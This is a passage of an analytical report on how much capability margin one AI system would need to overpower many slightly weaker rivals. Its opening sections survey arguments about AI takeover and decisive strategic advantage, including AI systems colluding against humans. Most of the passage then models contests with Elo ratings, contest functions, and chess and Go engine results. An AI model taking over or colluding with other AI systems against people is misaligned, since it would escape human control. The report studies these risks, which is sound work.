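# How much capability margin one AI system needs to prevail against many slightly weaker ones

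## What is being asked, and why does it matter for AI risk?

Debates about the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often center on whether one AI system could overpower everyone who resisted it. The people resisting would have AI systems too, and because several companies and governments develop AI at the same time, some of those systems might be almost as capable as the dangerous one. A system far cleverer than any unaided human may be only a little cleverer than the next best system, and that smaller advantage would have to be enough for it to take over.

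In this report, the leader is the most capable AI system in a contest, and the others are its rivals. A coalition is several rivals acting together against the leader. The capability margin is how far the leader's ability exceeds that of one typical rival, on some stated scale. The scale matters because two systems can score within a few points of each other on an exam even if one beats the other far more often than it loses. The same terms apply to chess players and armies.

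People who write about the long-run future of AI tend to picture either one system that ends up dominant or, as in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a fairly stable balance among many systems that compete and cooperate. Which picture is realistic depends a good deal on how large a capability margin the leading system needs to prevail against the others.

### The argument that rivals will check a leader

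The hopeful argument is that an AI system is dangerous only relative to those who resist it, just as an army with rifles is far more dangerous to people with spears than to another army with rifles. Those who resist a rogue AI system will have nearly as capable AI systems of their own, along with most of the world's money, computers and weapons. So a system with only a small lead will fail if it tries to take over, and it probably won't try if it can foresee that failure.

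The economist Robin Hanson has defended a version of this for years. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he expected AI to progress in small steps, with many organizations supplying it and the best system in each area facing "many similarly able competitors". He argued that an AI system tempted to seize power would face the same restraints as people today, mostly legal punishment and social disapproval. It would also have reason to fear that a first seizure of power would make it easier for others to seize power from it next. But Hanson allowed that a large group of AI systems and their human allies might try to seize power together if they thought they were strong enough.

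For a single system to do it alone, Hanson thinks something much stranger has to happen. He listed the conditions in *AI Risk Again*, a March 2023 post on Overcoming Bias. One small venture must find an innovation so potent that its AI grows from tiny, relative to the world economy, to more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including all other AI systems. The venture must keep competitors from using the innovation during this growth, and the system must manage its own enormous internal coordination. Hanson grants that this is logically possible but finds it wildly unlike anything in past experience. His standard for success is very high, though, because a leader has to outweigh the entire rest of the world only if the rest of the world acts as one and its strengths add up in full, and neither is obvious.

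Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, put the point more bluntly in a 2019 exchange with other researchers, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He wrote that a second machine designed only to neutralize an evil superintelligent one "will win every time", provided it has similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones. He compared such defenders to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems. His argument depends on specialized machines winning in every case, and he offered no evidence that they do. When the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar proposal for armed "protector robots", Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook, called it terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, another neural network pioneer, took Russell to mean that the guards would carry weapons and might have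 the same faulty goals as the machines they guarded against.

By 2023 LeCun had a different argument. Asked about people who would use AI to do harm, he told The Hub, a Canadian outlet, that the good people are more numerous and better funded and so "will have more powerful AI". If he is right, the defenders have the lead, and the problem of the small margin doesn't arise, at least for that kind of threat. His argument doesn't address the case where the most capable system has itself gone wrong.

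The most careful statement comes from Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk. Grace pointed out that the "human-level" standard keeps rising because people keep acquiring better tools. An AI system that made art on its own initiative would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 who had an image generator. If people always have tools that can do what autonomous systems can do, those systems may never get an overwhelming lead on the tasks that matter. Grace did not rule out such a lead. She thought autonomous systems would keep a real advantage in some kinds of work, such as responding to strategic situations that change quickly. Conflicts are situations of this kind, so the argument is weaker for them.

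The argument came up again in 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the book assumes a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter, and spends little space defending the assumption. She noted that even *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme scenario, forecasts several competing AIs that grow more capable over years.

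*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in his newsletter Understanding AI, responds to the same book. Lee observed that a person playing against a chess program can run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives about an even chance. He expected rival laboratories to match the first superhuman AI within a few months. For Lee, the question is therefore whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

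The chess example does not fully support the conclusion, because the person in it borrows the *same* program as the opponent. Someone who borrows the second-best program has less than an even chance, and may have a very poor one if the best program is reliably a little better. Lee himself says that in chess "even a small difference in intelligence can be decisive", because both sides start with equal resources. His confidence about the real world therefore rests less on the adviser than on the fact that a rogue AI system would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have.

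### The reply that a small lead may be enough

In many contests, the better competitor takes most of the prize even if the lead is small. A sprinter who runs one percent faster than another finishes a meter ahead over a hundred meters, and wins nearly every race if both run to form. Grace makes the related observation that extra ability in competitive tasks doesn't run into diminishing returns in the usual way, because its value depends on what the opponent can do. If taking over the world resembles a sprint, AI systems nearly as capable as the strongest one may not be able to stop it.

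The hopeful argument also assumes that the rivals would be on humanity's side. Yudkowsky has argued that many equally capable AI systems with different goals would not protect anyone, because they might cooperate well enough to function as one. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post partly in answer to Yudkowsky, describes an ideal version of such a bargain, in which the systems read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared set of goals that gives each as much influence over the future as it could have expected to win by fighting. Humans might be left out of the bargain. Nobody has seen AI systems strike such a bargain over anything so large, but the possibility means that we can't count every rival as a defender.

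### What it means to prevail

People on both sides of this argument use "win" to mean different things. A leader might win one contest, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. It might win most of a long series of contests, as a trading firm does when it comes out ahead over a year despite many losing days. Or it might gain lasting control over all its rivals together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had lasting control in mind when he defined a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a lead in technology and other things large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require much more than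 destruction, because the winner might have to be safe from every later attack as well. An AI system that wrecked civilization and perished along with it would never have held a decisive strategic advantage. A leading AI system could therefore do terrible harm with a capability margin too small to let it rule.

An example shows how much the needed margin changes. Suppose contests have no draws, one result does not affect the next, and the leader wants to be 90 percent sure of prevailing.

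- To win one contest against one rival, it needs a 90 percent chance in that contest.
- To win most of 101 contests against that rival, it needs only a little over 56 percent in each, because luck evens out over a long series and a slight edge shows through.
- To beat ten such rivals one after another without a single defeat, it needs about 99 percent in each, since 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.90.

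A leader with a 56 percent chance of winning each contest is a strong favorite in the long series but has only about one chance in three hundred of getting past all ten rivals. Someone who watched it win many series might mistakenly think it unstoppable. Its frequent losses might instead make it look harmless, which would also be a mistake if real-world outcomes were decided by series.

Ten victories in a row are only a rough model of lasting control. Each victory can make the next one easier. If the leader takes over its first rival's computers, it faces the second with a larger margin, so the early contests are the hardest. The leader may also survive a defeat and try again. But it may have to face several of the ten rivals at once, and new ones may appear later.

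Timing also matters. According to one reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have enough time to deal with potential challengers. The draft *The polarity problem* describes, and criticizes as too vague, the natural first thought that one system will dominate if it gains power quickly compared with the lag before the second arrives. The capability margin that a lead of some months provides depends on how fast the systems are improving.

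### Three questions that decide the answer

The margin an AI system needs to prevail against many slightly weaker ones depends on how steeply its chance of winning rises with the margin, how far the rivals' strengths add up, and whether the rivals act together. Writers on AI risk often argue for an answer to one of these questions without addressing the others.

Steepness varies widely between activities. It is very high in a sprint and low in a single hand of poker, where a beginner regularly beats a professional. In noughts and crosses it falls to zero once both players know the game, because every game is then a draw, however skilled they are. Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players, provide an exact way to express the idea. Lee's doubts about the book are about steepness too. He thinks that battles and elections are too complicated for even the smartest participant to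 predict. If he is right, extra intelligence raises the chance of winning less in those contests than it does in chess.

Whether strengths add up depends on the task. Ten people in a tug-of-war pull nearly ten times as hard as one, but ten high jumpers can't clear a greater height than the best of them can alone. Grace gives a similar example from math in a footnote: if several people can solve problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, then perhaps human society as a whole can't solve a ten either. The first AI system that could would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet ahead of everyone combined. If conflict between AI systems is like the tug-of-war, the leader needs an enormous margin to prevail, but if it is like the high jump, a crowd of slightly weaker defenders is little more effective than one of them.

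The defenders may not have the advantage in numbers, either, because a leading system that can run many copies of itself is, for some purposes, many systems. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky addressed the objection that a "balance of power" among many AI owners would stop any one of them. Part of his case for worry is that AI systems of merely human ability could become dangerous by quickly coming to rival human civilization in population and resources.

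The rivals' combined capability matters only if they act together. Each may prefer to let others do the resisting, make a deal with the leader, or fail to notice the threat in time. Hanson uses the difficulty of coordination to explain why seizures of power are rare, but the same difficulty would hamper a coalition trying to stop one.

### Why look at games and wars?

There is no record of AI systems fighting for control of the world, so we have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in games. People have played enormous numbers of games under fixed rules and with clear results. Players' ratings measure how much better one player is than another and predict how often the better player will win. Experimenters can also let several weak players consult against a strong one, or give a chess program more time to think, and record the results.

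Lee's complaint that chess is a poor model of the world is still fair. Both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. The players also start with equal forces, whereas a conflict with a rogue AI system would probably start with very unequal ones. Chess differs from real conflict in ways Lee doesn't mention, too. The loser of a real conflict may never get a second chance, whereas a chess player can start the next game at full strength. Chess players also can't capture an opponent's computers, persuade a spectator to join in, or decline to play.

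Wars have many features that chess lacks. The sides start unequal, information is poor, allies may or may not join, and defeat can be permanent. Historians can also compare small, good armies with large, mediocre ones, which is close to the problem of one leader and many rivals. But no army had a reliable rating before the battle, so any estimate of its quality depends heavily on how the battle went and is hard to separate from the effects of weapons, terrain, supply and luck. The soldiers on both sides were also human, and humans differ from one another much less than a future AI system might differ from its rivals. An AI system, unlike an officer, could also be copied a thousand times overnight, and opposing sides could run copies of the same system.

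## How does a rating gap translate into a chance of winning?

The simplest useful model of a contest gives each player one positive number, its strength, and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths added together. If the players have strengths s₁ and s₂, the first one wins with probability

p = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952, and s is the player's Bradley–Terry strength. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains the model as a lottery, an analogy it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to its strength, and one random draw decides the winner, so a player with three tickets against one wins 75 percent of the time. The model does not specify what strength consists of. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric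 Games* (Wise, 2021) treats strength as whatever raises the odds of success, which we infer afterwards from who beat whom.

It isn't obvious that strengths should combine like this. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, gives one derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula, using a bowler and a batter in cricket. On each ball, each player performs well or badly. If both do well or both do badly, they go again. The contest ends when one does well and the other does badly. Adding up the probabilities gives the formula, with each side's strength equal to its odds of performing well.

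This means that a small difference in accuracy can matter a lot between players who rarely err. If one errs 1 percent of the time and the other 2 percent, their odds of performing well are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the more accurate player wins about 67 percent of their contests, even though the two would score 99 and 98 on an exam. Few real contests are this simple, but in any contest that goes on until someone makes a mistake, the ratio of the error rates matters much more than the difference between the exam scores.

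### From strength to rating

Strengths soon become unwieldy. In a chain of players who each beat the one below 75 percent of the time, the strengths run 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Logarithms turn this into a ladder with equal steps, which is what the physicist Arpad Elo's chess ratings provide. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the conversion: a player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength. Putting that into the first formula gives

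p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the first player's rating minus the second's. Only the difference counts, so adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no forecast. The number 400 has no deep meaning either. According to the University at Buffalo notes, American chess already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo chose the constant so that a lead of one class would be worth a score of about 75 percent. It actually comes to 76.

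| Rating gap | Ratio of strengths | Chance of winning a game without draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

The first 400 points of a lead raise the chance of winning by 41 percentage points, and the next 400 raise it by only 8. Fogelson and colleagues point out that strength measured against a fixed opponent can grow without limit while the win rate can't pass 100 percent. So people can disagree about the same pair of improving systems, because the lead may keep growing after it has almost stopped affecting who wins.

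Small gaps are hard to detect. Wise notes that it takes hundreds of games to establish a 20-point advantage reliably. When DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo, each new version had to win 55 percent of 400 games against the previous best before replacing it, a win rate that corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

### Long matches and fatal losses

A 57 percent chance of winning is only slightly better than a coin toss in a single game, but it becomes a large advantage over a long match. In 100 games without draws, the favorite expects 57 wins, and luck typically moves that total by about five games either way (the standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.57 × 0.43). The favorite fails to win the match only if it falls at least seven wins short of the expected total. The binomial distribution gives it about a 90 percent chance of winning the match and a 3 percent chance of a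 tie. In a match of only ten games, it wins 56 percent of the time and ties 22 percent. A longer match helps the favorite because its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

This arithmetic assumes that one game doesn't affect the next. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, tested that assumption on 72,576 maps (a map is roughly one match) of professional Counter-Strike, a team shooting game. Teams buy weapons with money they earned in earlier rounds, so winning one round makes a team more likely to win the next. If round results have correlation ρ, N rounds give only as much information as N / [1 + (N−1)ρ] independent ones. Parshakov estimated ρ at about 0.074, so a fifteen-round half gives as much information as a little over seven independent rounds.

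With the same correlation, the 100-game match would be worth about twelve independent games, and the favorite's chance of winning it would fall from 90 percent to roughly 70. Adding more games wouldn't help much, because even an endless match would provide no more information than 13 or 14 independent games. A conflict in which early gains make later ones easier is probably more like Counter-Strike than a series of independent chess games, so a slight edge would predict the final result less reliably than the simple calculation suggests.

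In sports leagues, the best team often fails to finish first, even though its rivals don't cooperate against it. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, used betting odds to compare four North American leagues and found that a typical game of hockey or baseball is much closer to a coin toss than one of basketball or American football. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) reports that the weaker baseball team wins 44 percent of games, and that the strongest team in the league has only a 31 percent chance of ending the 162-game season with the best record. In basketball, the weaker team wins 37 percent of games, and the strongest team has a 45 percent chance of finishing with the best record. The strongest baseball team would be a clear favorite over any one rival across a season that long, but it has 29 rivals, and one of them is likely to have a lucky year.

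Playing more games helps the best team. *How to Choose a Champion* models a league in which the weaker team has the same chance of an upset in every game. It finds that the best team becomes nearly certain to finish first only once each team plays many more games than the square of the number of teams. For thirty teams, that means well over 900 games each. The weakest team's chance of winning the league shrinks exponentially as the season gets longer. Knockout tournaments produce far more upset champions than leagues do.

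A knockout is the extreme case because one loss is final. The leader's chance of surviving n rounds is pⁿ, as with the ten rivals in the previous section. The ratio of the leader's Bradley–Terry strength to a rival's equals the average number of contests the leader wins before its first loss, which is ten with a 400-point lead and a hundred with an 800-point lead.

To have a 90 percent chance of avoiding any loss, a leader needs a lead of about 380 points for one contest, 790 for ten and 1,190 for a hundred. Each tenfold increase in the number of contests adds about 400 points to the required lead. A lead of about 50 points is enough for a 90 percent chance of winning *most* of a hundred independent contests.

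### When the lead is in resources

Ratings start from results and work back to strength. Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars usually go the other way. They start with what each side puts in and ask what chance of winning it buys, and they call the formula a contest success function. The best-known one is due to the economist Gordon Tullock. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes it in terms of each side's resources, C₁ and C₂:

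p₁ = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with strength equal to resources raised to the power m. The exponent m measures how decisive resources are, and how much a 10 percent lead improves the chance of winning depends almost entirely on m.

| Exponent m | Chance of winning with 10% more resources | Resources needed for a 90% chance, relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 81 times |
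| 1 | 52% | 9 times |
| 3 | 57% | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 72% | 1.25 times |
| 50 | 99% | 1.04 times |

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) explain in *Contest Functions* where the exponent, m, could come from. Each side's performance is its effort multiplied by random luck, and the better performance wins. When luck varies enormously, m is close to zero and the contest is almost a pure lottery, but when luck hardly varies, m is huge and the side with more effort almost always wins. The sprint from the previous section has a very high exponent when both runners are in form, and a single hand of poker has a low one.

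Hirshleifer thought the ratio form was often wrong for conflict. It implies that a side that puts in nothing loses everything, however little its opponent spends, and yet countries that surrender usually keep something. The alternative that Hirshleifer proposed depends on the difference between the two sides' resources:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here k plays the role of the exponent. Tullock's formula depends on the ratio between the two sides, so 110 against 100 gives the same chance as 1,100 against 1,000. Hirshleifer's depends on the absolute gap, which is ten times as large in the second case, so with k at 0.04 the chance rises from 60 percent to 98. If AI systems and the resources behind them keep growing, a constant 10 percent lead would remain a modest advantage under Tullock's formula but become an overwhelming one under Hirshleifer's.

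Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit clashes on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to fit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Both sides always commit something under the ratio form, but under the difference form a side that values the prize much less than its opponent may do best to commit nothing. In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, such a side spends nothing and still keeps about 7 percent of the prize.

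The Elo formula belongs to both families because it is a ratio form when written in strengths and a difference form when written in ratings. Jia and colleagues show that the two forms are equivalent if we replace effort by its logarithm. The disagreement is really about which quantity to call resources, and data may not settle it. They also explain that researchers seldom observe effort directly, can't easily quantify factors such as morale and logistics, and find that competing formulas fit the same results almost equally well. Nobody has measured the exponent for a struggle between AI systems, so we can't yet convert a 10 percent advantage in capability into a chance of winning.

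### What ratings take for granted

A single rating per player can describe a game only if the game is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) stresses that Elo ratings also require the gaps between players to add up, so if A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, then A's odds against C must be exactly 9 to 1.

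When they don't, the ratings can place the likely loser of a match above the likely winner. Say A wins 55 percent of games against both B and C, while B wins 95 percent against C. If everyone plays everyone equally often, B collects more points than A by beating C so often, and Elo rates B higher even though A is the favorite when they meet. LeCun's specialized defender, designed only to neutralize one dangerous machine, would be like A. Its overall rating might be poor and would be little help in predicting the one contest it was built for.

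Real games contain rock-paper-scissors cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that among human chess players these cycles are most common at middle skill levels and rarer toward the top and bottom. *JiangJun* (2023) finds the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of Chinese chess. If AI systems follow it, a rating gap should predict the winner more reliably between two systems near the top than between two mediocre ones. Both datasets come from human players, though, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that cycles also occur among Go programs.

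Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and people's votes between chatbots. For most of the sets, including chess and Go, they calculated ratings from one part of the data and checked whether these improved on the best Bradley–Terry fit to the rest, which they couldn't do if the model were true. The chatbot votes needed a variant of this test. The model failed on all eight sets. Yet in six of them, Elo and its close relatives still predicted the next result better than more flexible systems that allow for cycles. Tang and colleagues think this is mainly because most players play too few games for a complicated system to learn much about them. The Elo curve is therefore a good forecasting tool for ordinary pairings, but this is only weak evidence that it would work for an unusual pairing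 that nobody has seen before.

A rating gap also applies only within one game and one pool of players. In March 2024, the international chess federation, FIDE, raised the ratings of weaker players because forecasts for players rated below 2000 no longer matched results well. According to the University at Buffalo notes, a player rated 1500 moved to 1700 and one rated 1900 moved to 1940. Without any change in either player's skill, the gap between them shrank from 400 points to 240, and the stronger player's forecast score dropped from 91 percent to 80 percent.

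Copies of a player can also distort the ratings in a pool, which matters for software because it can be copied. If one player always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, all three get equal ratings. If five more copies of the rock player join, paper's rating rises far above scissors', even though scissors still beats paper every time.

Finally, the formula predicts a score, which equals the chance of winning only if there are no draws. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score 76 percent, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses. In a knockout where a loss eliminates a player and a draw is replayed, a player with the first record has about a 6 percent chance of surviving ten rounds, while a player with the second is certain to survive. Jia and colleagues describe formulas that allow for draws. The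 lottery picture extends to the simplest of these if some tickets belong to neither player and the game is a draw when one of them comes up. In games between the strongest chess programs, a very large share of the tickets belong to neither player.

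## What happens to small leads when players approach perfect play?

Chess is very probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake. As players improve, they make fewer mistakes serious enough to lose, so more of their games end in draws. One player can then be clearly better than another without winning much more often. This is saturation, where further gains in ability hardly change results because play is already close to perfect.

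Chess programs, or engines, have reached that state in games with balanced openings. The developers of Stockfish, which has dominated computer chess for years, report that top engines draw close to 100 percent of such games against engines of similar strength. Long thinking times and powerful hardware raise the draw rate further.

Correspondence chess is similar. Its players have days to think about a move, and the rules let them consult engines. The final of the 34th World Correspondence Championship began in December 2024. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that the players had finished 54 percent of the games by August 2026, all of them draws. Some of the remaining games may still be won, since the hardest-fought games often last longest.

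Winning used to be much easier. Jon Edwards, the 32nd correspondence chess champion, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that Hans Berliner took the fifth title with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards needed a margin of only two, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In another game of that final, Edwards had a promising plan, but it required more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw.

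### Two ratings from one result

Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5 points out of 100, which the Elo formula converts into a small lead of about 60 Elo points. The match still leaves little doubt about which engine is better. If the two were equal, the first would win 19 or more of the 21 decisive games in only about one in 9,000 such matches. If we ignore the draws, the lead comes to about 390 Elo points.

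Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 60-point figure predicts the score of the next match. The 390-point figure predicts who would win if the engines replayed every draw until one of them won, which would take about five games on average. It gives the better engine a 90 percent chance. The weaker engine therefore avoids defeat in 81 games out of 100 if a draw ends the contest, but has only a 10 percent chance of winning if draws are replayed.

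### Why engine tournaments use uneven openings

The best-known engine tournament is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where each season ends in a 100-game final between two engines. The organizers start these games from openings that favor one color rather than the normal position, and the engines play each opening twice, once with each color.

TCEC explains that closely matched engines with long thinking times would draw nearly 90 percent of their games without biased openings. If 95 of 100 games were draws, one engine might become champion by winning three games to two, a result that two equal engines could easily produce by luck.

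Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes how the organizers mostly picked openings evaluated at around 1.00 for the Season 28 final. On Stockfish's scale, 1.00 means the favored side has a 50 percent chance of beating an equal opponent, while 0.00 means a nearly certain draw. The games therefore start on the border between a win and a draw, where a little extra skill can change the result.

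As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an engine wins a game if it finishes at least one pawn ahead. The better engine gains 0.1 of a pawn per game on average, and luck typically shifts the total by 0.4 of a pawn in either direction.

- From an even start, the better engine gets a full pawn ahead in about 1 percent of games and its rival does so in 0.3 percent. Everything else is a draw, and the rating gap is 3 points.
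- If White starts one pawn ahead, the better engine wins 60 percent of its games as White and its rival wins 40 percent. The other games are draws, and the rating gap is 34 points.
- If White starts two pawns ahead, White wins nearly every game, whichever engine is playing White. The gap falls to about 2 points.

Neither engine's ability changes between the three cases. Only the starting position does.

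Real engines behave in much the same way. In tests reported in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Stefan Pohl had Stockfish 16 play another strong engine, Torch 1, from many sets of openings. From one balanced set, Stockfish won 64 games, lost 20 and drew 916, a lead of 15 Elo points. From a set that gave White a clear advantage, it won 335, lost 96 and drew 569, a lead of 85 points. The ratio of wins to losses was a little over three to one in both tests, though it was seven to one in a second balanced set. The lead grew mainly because fewer games were drawn, which gave the stronger engine more chances to win.

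With Pohl's most lopsided set of openings, the lead fell back to 67 points, because White won so often that many pairs of games ended with one win each. Pohl recommends choosing openings so that engines draw about 45 to 60 percent of their games. A post on Stockfish's development site, *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, reports the same problem in a match between two copies of Stockfish, one of which could examine twice as many positions. That copy was much stronger, but about a quarter of the openings were so uneven that it still couldn't win the pair.

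### What Stockfish's small lead has won

Stockfish has won most TCEC finals since 2018. Chessdom lists the results, and the table converts four of them into Elo leads, first with draws and then without.

| Final | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo lead | Elo lead without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 11 (2018) | 20 | 78 | 2 | 63 | 400 |
| Season 14 (2018–19) | 10 | 81 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Season 28 (2025) | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 | 94 |
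| Season 29 (2026) | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 | 100 |

The first and last of these finals both ended 59 to 41, but Stockfish lost two games in 2018 and 23 in 2026. Much of the difference comes from the uneven openings, which give each engine a number of positions that are hard to save. The extra losses therefore don't necessarily mean that Stockfish's rivals have become much better at beating it.

The Season 28 final against Leela Chess Zero, for years Stockfish's main rival, lets us separate the two causes. We can work out from a blog post, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), that Stockfish came out ahead on 19 of the 50 openings, each played as a pair of games, and Leela on 5. The engines won one game each on 16 openings and drew both games on the other 10. So 16 of Stockfish's 21 losses came from openings that Leela also lost when it had the bad side.

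An engine won an opening from both sides only once in the match, and only because Leela ran out of time in a drawn position. Stockfish's lead was enough to win many games from good starting positions and draw many from bad ones, but it was almost never enough to win from a bad one.

Even so, Stockfish's lead has been enough to keep the title. It beat Reckless, a newer engine, in the Season 29 final to win its twelfth season title in a row. In those twelve finals, its lead ranged from about 14 to 67 points. If its results on the Season 28 openings reflected its true chances, it would fail to win only about one such match in a thousand.

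Stockfish and Reckless also finished further apart in the final than in the league stage of Season 29, where each engine plays several others. Stockfish scored 35 points and Reckless 34 in the league stage, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*, but Stockfish won the final by 18 points. Luck may explain part of the contrast, but two engines can also score about equally against weaker opponents even if one is stronger head-to-head.

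Stockfish has been less dominant in TCEC's other events. During the same run of season titles, it failed to win the eleventh TCEC Cup, a knockout, and the sixth and seventh TCEC Swiss, which have large fields. As in sports, small leads are less secure in these formats.

Stockfish's developers enter a stronger version every season, so its run of twelve titles doesn't mean that one program kept a fixed advantage. In tests against its predecessor, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. Stockfish 19, released later that year, gained up to 44 more and won over three times as many pairs as it lost. Chess programs are still improving, although the gains barely show in games from balanced openings.

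### Go, where half a point rules out draws

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. The half point prevents ties, because players can only score whole points on the board.

A komi of 7 allows ties, so it gives a rough test of how close players are to perfection. If best play puts Black exactly 7 points ahead, two perfect players would tie every game.

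KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, published in 2020 by KataGo's developer, lightvector, gives the program's estimates of Black's chances of winning at different komi, based on self-play. On the full 19×19 board under Chinese rules, Black's chance was 56 percent with a komi of 6.5 and 41 percent with 7.5. A game that would be tied at 7 is a win for Black at 6.5 and for White at 7.5, so the difference suggests that about 15 percent of games would be ties at 7, provided KataGo plays much the same way at each komi. The same subtraction works for smaller boards.

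| Board | Komi that allows ties | Implied share of ties |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 9 | 97% |
| 9×9 | 7 | 57% |
| 13×13 | 7 | 29% |
| 19×19 | 7 | 15% |

KataGo is probably close to perfect on the smallest board and far from perfect on the full board. These figures come from fast games with some deliberate randomness, and lightvector expected half a point to matter more in serious play. Today's networks are stronger than those of 2020, so the share of ties may have risen.

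A hobbyist's experiment from the same year gave similar evidence. In *KataGo 7 komi self-play games*, a forum thread, the poster gave the program far more thinking time and had it play eight full-board games against itself at 7 komi. One game was a tie, and several others ended with margins of roughly 8 to 72 points. A program that is behind may take risks that increase its margin of defeat, so the margins exaggerate its errors. But their variation shows that its play was imperfect, since two perfect players would have finished with the same margin every time.

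KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* gives Black a 7-point lead with best play on a 9×9 Go board, so a komi (the points given to White for moving second) of 7 would make the game a draw. Earlier versions of the program judged one first move by Black to be playable, and a search of hundreds of millions of steps found nothing wrong with it. A newer network, trained specially for the small board, then found a reply that seems to win for White. According to the project's notes, other deep mistakes almost certainly remain.

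Husna (2024), in the thesis *Analyzing KataGo*, tested the program more directly against perfect play, using endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small separate regions. An exact solver can solve each region and then find the best move overall. Husna had the solver play perfect games from these puzzles, took 126 positions from those games, and had KataGo play the solver from them. KataGo kept the win in 90.8 percent of cases. In an easier set, it won every time.

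Husna and Müller (2025) report in *Analysing KataGo* that KataGo found a correct move in 73.6 percent of the 22 original puzzles after a short search. Longer searches did not reliably help. With the stronger of two networks, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the search grew toward 100,000 steps. In one puzzle, KataGo failed to find the only winning move even after more than 200,000 steps, most of them spent on a losing move.

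These puzzles are harder than most endgames because White can win by only half a point, so a single mistake loses the game. But a strong program should be closest to perfect play in an endgame, when most of the board is settled. The errors on these puzzles and the low share of ties suggest that top Go programs are still far from perfect play on the full board.

Husna and Müller's data also show how an easy test can hide a difference in ability. Their two networks were rated about 13,500 and 7,100 in games between versions of KataGo. Such ratings tend to exaggerate gaps, but the weaker network would still have essentially no chance against the stronger one in a full game. But on the 126 positions, with a short search, the stronger network chose a correct move 98 percent of the time and the weaker one 84 percent.

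Players can also be further from perfect play than people think. Husna and Müller describe how researchers completely solved awari, an African board game, in 2002. The solution showed that the two best programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, had chosen a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time.

Small leads in skill stop deciding games as players approach perfect play, even when a half-point komi rules out draws. On the 7×7 board, KataGo gives Black a 99 percent chance of winning with a komi of 8.5 and a 2 percent chance with 9.5. At that level the komi decides the winner, so two players who swap colors win one game each. A small lead still matters in full-board Go because even the best programs make mistakes there.

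### When does a draw protect the weaker side?

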